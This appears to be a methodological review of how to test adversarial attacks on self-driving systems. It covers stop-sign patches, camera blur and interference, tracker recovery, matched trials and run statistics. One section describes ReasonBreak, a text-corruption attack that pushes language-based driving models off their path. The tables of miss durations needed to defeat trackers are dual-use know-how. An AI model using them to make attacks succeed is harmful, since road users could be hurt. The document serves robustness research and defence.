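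Learned driving policies can also make large errors under attack, but many of the tests are open-loop. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three learned policies on a real car at three junctions and perturbed the numbers that described the car and its surroundings to the policy. Under the stronger of two attacks, the error in the end point of the predicted path rose from within 10 cm to 5 to 8 m. But the car never followed these predictions, so the test does not show whether the next prediction would have corrected the error.

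Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) did connect the policy to a simulated car in *AD²*. They tested two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130 m route with dense traffic. The attacks changed only the camera images, although both agents also use other sensors. One attack blurred the images, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. The others added either ghost objects or coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference. The attacker had no access to either agent.

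The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The table shows the results for the blur attack, along with the car's average distance from the middle of its lane.

| Frames blurred | Transfuser, score | Transfuser, distance | Interfuser, score | Interfuser, distance |
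|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.23 m | 74.2 | 0.14 m |
| Every frame | 0.1 | 1.47 m | 1.5 | 5.13 m |
| Every fourth frame | 18 | 0.13 m | 26.1 | 0.10 m |
| Every eleventh frame | 36 | 0.22 m | 70 | 0.19 m |

Blurring every frame lowered both scores by about 98% or more. With three clean frames between blurred ones, both cars kept to their lanes as well as they did without an attack, so the steering errors evidently faded, but the violations persisted. Transfuser completed the whole route with a score of 18, which corresponds to hitting one pedestrian and two vehicles.

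The world-model agents lost very little when an attack reached only every fourth frame. The blur changes the image much more than the perturbations in *ARB4WM* do, which may explain part of the difference. The length of the drive and the scoring also matter. At 20 frames a second, attacking every eleventh frame means nearly two attacked frames a second, or about 370 over the whole route at an average speed of 20 km/h. If each has a 0.3% chance of causing a collision, the chance of at least one collision is about 67%. An agent that recovers from almost every bad frame can still score badly, because a later recovery does not cancel the penalty for a collision.

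The effect of the other two attacks did not depend on their frequency in any regular way. Under strong electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 100 when every fourth frame was affected but only 21.6 with every eleventh. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion happens to cover something important. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. The scores match the penalties from single drives (21.6, for example, is exactly the score after three collisions with vehicles), and running one more red light would lower a score by 30%.

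Interfuser generally lost less under attack than Transfuser, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a safety controller that limits its actions. The same caution made it so slow that, without any attack, it ran out of time after completing 74% of the route. It finished the route in several of the attacked drives and scored a perfect 100 in three of them. Its score without an attack is therefore a poor baseline for measuring the damage an attack did.

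## How to test an attack on the whole system

Even a closed-loop test, such as the one of Transfuser and Interfuser, may not show how much harm an attack did. A system-level test should establish whether the attack changed the machine's behavior and, if not, what stopped the error.

For years, few researchers ran such tests. The 2022 survey by Shen and colleagues has 63 entries on attacks and defences, of which only 16 (25.4%) included any system-level evaluation. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. By contrast, every attack study in drone security tested the whole system, as did 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition. One obstacle was the cost of a full-size research vehicle, about $250,000. These figures describe the field up to about 2021, and many of the closed-loop tests in the earlier sections are newer.

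In their taxonomy, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note a lack of research on why some attacks on a model never cause a system-level failure. Their own collection of 21 papers, narrowed from 9,748 search results, cannot fill this gap. It includes only papers that reported a system-level failure, so it shows how attacks succeed but not how often they fail.

### What a per-frame average leaves out

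As the earlier stop-sign tests showed, an average over frames hides where the misses occur and whether they are consecutive. But a measure that accounts for consecutive misses can mislead too. Shen and colleagues tested three stop-sign attacks in a simulator at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. Besides the average, they calculated each attack's best success rate over any 50 consecutive frames. RP2 and SIB reached 100% on this measure at 10 mph, but neither caused a violation in any of the 45 combinations of speed, light and weather. The third attack, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m, but the car ran the sign only at 10 mph.

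The tracker explains most of this. By the time the attacks became strong, the tracker was already following the sign and the car had committed to stopping. At 10 mph the car captures more frames over the same distance, so ShapeShifter made the detector miss the sign for long enough that the tracker deleted its track. In the later tests by Wang and colleagues, a higher speed helped the attacker because the car had to start braking farther from the sign. An attack can get weaker or stronger as speed increases, so a test at one speed is weak evidence of how the attack will perform at another.

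Component tests are still useful. Researchers can run enough of them to screen many patterns, and can use them to check whether a software update has made a detector weaker. If researchers record the results by distance and keep the order of hits and misses, they can also use the results to predict what a tracker will do.

A component test can be more informative about a defence than about an attack. If a detector keeps finding the sign at every relevant distance under a strong attack designed against it, the later modules receive a correct sign whatever their settings are. But this covers only attacks that have to fool the detector, so it would not cover the attacks in which a person's movements confused the tracker while every detection was correct.

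### Naming the harmful outcome

A test of a stop-sign attack needs a definition of failure before the first run, such as the front of the car crossing the stop line before the car stops. Otherwise researchers can check several measures afterwards and report the one on which the attack did best.

It also helps to record how severe each failure was. Shen and colleagues logged whether the car stopped, whether it crossed the stop line and how far past it went. Stopping 30 cm too late and driving through at 25 mph both break the rule, but driving through is much more dangerous to crossing traffic.

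### Running matched trials

Each attacked run needs a control run with an unaltered sign and the same starting position, speed, lighting and traffic. If the car also fails to stop at the unaltered sign, the attack did not cause the violation. Wang and colleagues did not include this comparison in their simulated stop-sign tests, so some of the violations at 35 mph are hard to interpret.

A third run should use a sign with a random pattern of the same size and similar colours, because covering part of the sign may be enough to hide it from the detector. The robot experiments with OpenVLA-OFT used a random patch for the same purpose.

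Repeating the unaltered run is also worthwhile, because simulators and driving software often involve some randomness and two unaltered runs can end differently. If the vehicle's stopping point varies by 20 cm between unaltered runs, a 20 cm difference between an altered and an unaltered run is not evidence that the attack had an effect.

### Logging the error after each module

If the car stops despite the attack, the pattern may have failed to fool the detector, or the tracker may have kept following the object while the detector missed it. A tester can tell which happened by logging each module's output.

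| Output to log | What to look for in the stop-sign test |
|---|---|
| Detector | Distances at which it misses the sign, and how many frames in a row |
| Tracker | Whether the misses reach R, and when a new track appears |
| Planner | Whether the planned path still ends at the stop line |
| Controller | When it brakes, and how hard |
| Vehicle | Speed and position at the line |

If the detector's log shows five misses in a row but the outputs from the tracker onwards match the unaltered run, the tracker compensated for the misses. If the stop is missing from the planner's output but the car stops anyway, a later component, such as emergency braking, must have stopped it.

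The comparison is cleanest until the two cars start to move differently. After that, their cameras capture different views, so a new difference between the detectors' outputs may come from the view instead of the pattern.

Researchers can also check more directly in a simulator by repeating an attacked run but giving the planner the correct track of the sign. If the violation disappears, the error in the track caused it. If the car still fails to stop, the attack must have affected it by another route. Something similar happened in OpenPilot, where a road patch bent both the detected lane lines and the predicted path meant to back them up.

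### Varying speed, timing, duration and the tracker

An attack tested at a single setting can look harmless or devastating by luck. But testing every combination of, say, three speeds, five starting distances, five durations and three trackers means 225 settings, or 2,250 runs with ten repetitions each. That is practical in a simulator but not on a test track. It is better to calculate roughly which settings should change the outcome and put most of the runs near them.

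In this example, the car travels at 25 mph, its camera takes 20 frames a second, its tracker has H = 4, and its planner has no map. If the planner has a track of the sign 18 m from the line, it starts to brake gently. If it gets the track later, it can still stop by braking fully as long as at least 10.4 m remain. The car runs the sign only if an unbroken series of misses deletes the track before the 18 m mark and keeps a new one from forming until less than 10.4 m remain. The table shows the shortest series of misses that does both.

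| Distance at the first miss | R = 6 | R = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 18 frames (0.9 s) | Track lasts until the car is braking |
| 30 m | 33 frames (1.7 s) | Track lasts until the car is braking |
| 45 m | 59 frames (3.0 s) | 59 frames (3.0 s) |

With R = 6, the easiest attack starts just before the car would brake. That attack does not remove the track in time when R = 40, but a three-second series of misses starting at 45 m defeats both trackers. The most informative runs use durations slightly above and below these values. If the car fails after ten misses, or stops after 80 that began at 45 m, the assumed model of the system is wrong, and the tester should be able to find the error in the logs.

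### Removing the perturbation

So far the pattern has stayed in place until the end of the run. Researchers can measure recovery by swapping in an unaltered sign partway through the approach. In a simulator, they can do this from saved states, as in the OpenVLA-OFT experiments.

Modules take different amounts of time to recover. The detector can find the sign in the next frame, but the tracker needs four frames, or about 2 m of road. In the example above, removing the pattern should help only if at least 12 m remain. If the car stops properly even when the pattern disappears at 8 m, it must have used another source of information about the sign, such as a map or a sign memory.

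This step keeps researchers from mistaking an ongoing attack for lasting damage. It also keeps them from assuming that the system has recovered just because the detector works again.

### Repeating the test with an adaptive attack

If an attack fails against a system it was not designed for, a better attack might still succeed. The stop-sign attacks that caused no violations became highly effective once Wang and colleagues redesigned them for the braking distance. The last step is therefore to repeat the test with an attack designed by someone who knows the tracker settings, the braking point and any defence. According to Shen and colleagues, only three of eight papers on defences in automated driving had done this by 2022.

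The adaptive attack should have the same physical limits as the original, such as one fixed print on one sign. The final test should use new starting positions and lighting, because an attacker can tune a pattern to the scenes used to score it.

If the adaptive attack also fails, the system may be robust, or the attacker's optimisation may have been poor. Researchers can check which by weakening the system, for example by setting R to 1. If the same optimisation then succeeds easily, it works, and the tracker caused the earlier failure. Even so, a failed search doesn't prove that no successful pattern exists.

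### One attack in open and closed loop

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) ran both kinds of test on two Nvidia driving models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. These models receive camera images and a text instruction, write a short explanation of what the car should do, and output a path. The attack changed capital letters, scrambled words or altered characters in the text but left the images unchanged, so the results don't measure the effect of adversarial patches. The same test method would work for patches too.

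In the open-loop test, the researchers tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text on each of 195 recorded samples. The attack succeeded if any version raised the predicted path's average distance from the real path by over 1 m more than the clean text did. In the closed-loop test, a simulated car drove 50 clips, and the model received one randomly corrupted text each time it ran, with no search for an effective one.

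A simulated car strays from the recorded path even with clean text, so Teymoorianfard and colleagues measured the excess deviation. Let d′(t) be the attacked car's distance from the recorded position at step t, and d₀(t) the distance of the car with clean text. The excess is

e(t) = d′(t) − d₀(t).

If the clean run is 0.8 m off and the attacked run is 1.1 m off, the excess error is 0.3 m. By default, an attack counted only if it kept the excess error above 0.5 m for at least four steps in a row, which ruled out brief jumps.

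| Test | Required error | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Over 1 m, average along the path | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Closed loop | Over 0.5 m for four steps | 72% | 48% |
| Closed loop | Over 1 m for four steps | 58% | 34% |
| Closed loop | Over 3 m for four steps | 32% | 20% |

The number of steps the error had to last made little difference. The closed-loop success rates were 76% and 50% when one step was enough, and 68% and 40% when eleven were required, so most of the successful attacks caused lasting deviations. The size of the required error mattered much more, which is a good reason to set it in advance.

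The attack did better in closed loop even though the attacker couldn't pick the best text. Small errors may have added up as the car moved. But a simulated drive also gives the attack many chances to succeed, and the two tests used different clips and different measures of error. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to apply the same corruptions to recorded and simulated versions of the same clips and score both versions the same way.

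The excess deviation has two weaknesses. It ignores direction, so if the clean run is 0.6 m to the left of the recorded path and the attacked run is 0.6 m to the right, the excess is zero although the cars are 1.2 m apart. It also compares the attacked run with only one clean run. A second clean run might differ from the first by more than 0.5 m and so count as a successful attack, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues do not report how often this would happen.

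A deviation also doesn't always lead to an accident. The attack pushed Alpamayo 1 off its path in 36 of the 50 clips, but successful attacks added only about three or four collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and some attacks made it do so less often. When wrong-lane and off-road events occurred, they came 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average under attack.

The models' written explanations were an even poorer guide to the driving. In open loop, the attack substantially changed parts of Alpamayo 1's explanation in 76% to 89% of samples, but the rate of predicted collisions in those cases fell slightly. (The closed-loop rates for explanations are uncertain. For Alpamayo 1, the main results give 48% to 62%, while an appendix table gives 78% to 90% under the default four-step rule.)

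Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tried a simple defence that corrects the spelling and format of the text before the model receives it. In open-loop tests, it lowered the attack's overall success rate in changing Alpamayo 1's explanation from 83.6% to 42.8%. They did not test an attacker who knew about the correction.

### How many runs are enough

If an attack causes a violation with probability p in each run, the chance of no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

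p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Runs without a violation | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The original stop-sign attacks caused no violations in ten runs per setting, which for any one setting rules out only violation rates above about 26%. If 2,000 cars a day pass an altered sign and 5% of them fail to stop, there are 100 violations a day, yet a ten-run test would show no violations about 60% of the time.

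The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated runs in a simulator are often correlated. Ten runs with the same starting position and the same random numbers provide no more information than one. In less extreme cases, a common approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scene and ρ is how strongly their outcomes correlate. With ten runs in each of ten scenes and ρ = 0.5, the 100 runs provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. A clean record then rules out only rates above 15%, rather than above 3% as it would with 100 independent runs. Adding new scenes is therefore usually more informative than repeating runs in the same scenes.

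With matched trials, only pairs with different outcomes give information about the attack's effect. If the attack does nothing, such a pair is equally likely to go either way. Suppose the car stops at the unaltered sign and runs the altered one in five pairs, and does the reverse in none. If the attack had no effect, the chance of a result this one-sided in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%. With six pairs it would be 3.1%, below the usual 5% limit. If an attack turns a stop into a violation in a fifth of all pairs, it takes about 30 pairs to get six.

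Testing many settings creates the opposite problem. If researchers apply the 5% significance threshold separately to each of 45 settings, they should expect about two false alarms even if the attack does nothing. They can reduce this risk by using a stricter threshold or by repeating the most striking results with new runs.

### Injecting errors instead of images

Researchers can also skip the image and change a module's output directly, which engineers call fault injection. For example, Wang and colleagues dropped stop-sign detections at random, and Chen and colleagues gave OpenPilot false distances. Fault injection gives researchers exact control over when an error starts and how long it lasts, but it cannot show that any pattern on a sign would cause that error.

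Injected misses should come in runs because real ones do. Suppose a detector misses a sign in 30% of frames. If the misses are independent, the average run lasts 1.4 frames, and only 0.24% of runs reach the six frames needed to delete a track with R = 6. If the detector still misses 30% of frames but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the average run lasts ten frames, and 0.9⁵, or 59%, of runs reach six. Over 100 frames, the independent misses delete the track 0.05 times on average, and the clustered ones 1.8 times.

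The simplest solution is to film the altered sign and replay the detector's hits and misses in their original order in simulation. The replay has to follow the car's distance from the sign rather than elapsed time, because a simulated car that brakes is farther away at a given moment than the filmed one was. A braking car also needs more frames to cover each metre, so the simulation should stretch the recorded runs of hits and misses to fill them. Drawing new random results for the extra frames would break up those runs.

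Testing with random errors, even realistic ones, cannot show how a system copes with errors an attacker chooses. Suppose a detector misses a sign in 20 of 40 frames. There are about 138 billion ways to arrange the misses, and all 20 come in a row in only 21 of them. Random testing would almost never try one of these, but an attacker would aim for them. The timed attacks by Jha and colleagues and the error search by Sadeghi and colleagues both produced crashes that random trials had rarely or never caused.

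Some injected faults don't resemble adversarial perturbations. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli that altered a simulated driving agent's neurons and weights as well as its camera images. The car collided, left its lane and ignored traffic lights. Altering a network's weights simulates faulty memory or an intruder with access to the software, so it doesn't show what a printed pattern could do.

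### Recordings, simulators and real vehicles

No single platform suits every step of the test.

| Platform | Best suited to finding out | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How the detector and tracker respond to real images | The car's response cannot change later images |
| Simulator | Outcomes and recovery over many exactly repeated settings | The images may differ from those of a real camera |
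| Small vehicle | How a real camera, computer and motors work together | Speeds, brakes and sensors differ from a full-size car's |
| Production car | What a system on the road actually does | Researchers usually cannot see each module's output |

Most of the 21 studies in the taxonomy used simulators. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out that simulators are cheaper, faster and safer than real vehicles, and that they give researchers more data about each run. Whether the results carry over to real vehicles depends on how realistic the simulated images are.

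Shen and colleagues checked this for ShapeShifter by comparing detection results from 20 real approaches to an altered stop sign with results from a similar simulated road. They found an average correlation of 0.75 and considered it sufficient for security tests. This is limited evidence, because a correlation of 0.75 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. Correlation also measures only whether detection rises and falls together in both settings. If the simulated detector found the sign half as often at every distance, the correlation would be perfect, but the tracker would receive very different input. Comparing detection rates and run lengths by distance would be more useful.

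Tests on small vehicles can reveal effects that a simulator may leave out. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested several attacks on small research robots that followed a track at 1 to 2 m/s. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack, and did ten more runs without an attack.

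In one attack, software on the robot computed a new perturbation for every third frame. The average steering deviation rose from 0.018 to 0.419 in the robot's own units, but the computation increased the processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%. The robot could have steered wrongly because the pixels were altered or because its images were out of date. Another attack only delayed the images. It cut the frame rate by 75.4%, but the steering deviation was just 0.067, so the delay alone probably explains little of the larger deviation. An attack that uses a printed pattern would not slow the robot's computer.

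Nguyen and colleagues did not measure collisions, lane departures or recovery. Steering deviation is a weak substitute, because it also rises when a robot steers back to the track after a mistake. Every attack also lasted until the end of the run, which left no time to observe a recovery.

Some of the statistics are also doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues mark the delay attack's effect on processing time as highly significant, but give it a 95% confidence interval from −1,104% to 3,738%, which includes zero. The interval for steering without an attack is about a third as wide as it should be for ten independent runs with the stated spread. The large differences in steering are probably real, but the exact intervals are unreliable.

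Another approach is to connect simulators to real vehicles. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from the driving simulator CARLA and can pass its control commands to real hardware and vehicles. The system includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks and supports Apollo, OpenPilot, two laboratory vehicles and five commercial ones. In principle, researchers could find the critical settings in simulation and retest only those on a real car.

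The platform can also record when a human driver takes over, and Liu and colleagues suggest comparing how often this happens with and without an attack. A nervous driver may take over from a car that would have stopped in time, so the comparison would need the same drivers in both conditions, and ideally they wouldn't know which runs include an attack. Liu and colleagues report no test results.

The US defence research agency DARPA points out that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model, and may not reflect real military operations. Its SABER programme aims to develop a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The programme's solicitation covers autonomous ground and air systems.

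DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits SABER's focus to discriminative AI, models that classify or detect things rather than generate text or images. It also accepts attacks on the surrounding system, such as tampering with a model's software environment. Such an attack could make a vehicle fail without any adversarial perturbation, so a success rate that combined both kinds of attack would not show whether tracking, fusion or the vehicle's motion had weakened the perturbations. The solicitation and the FAQ describe plans and contain no measurements.
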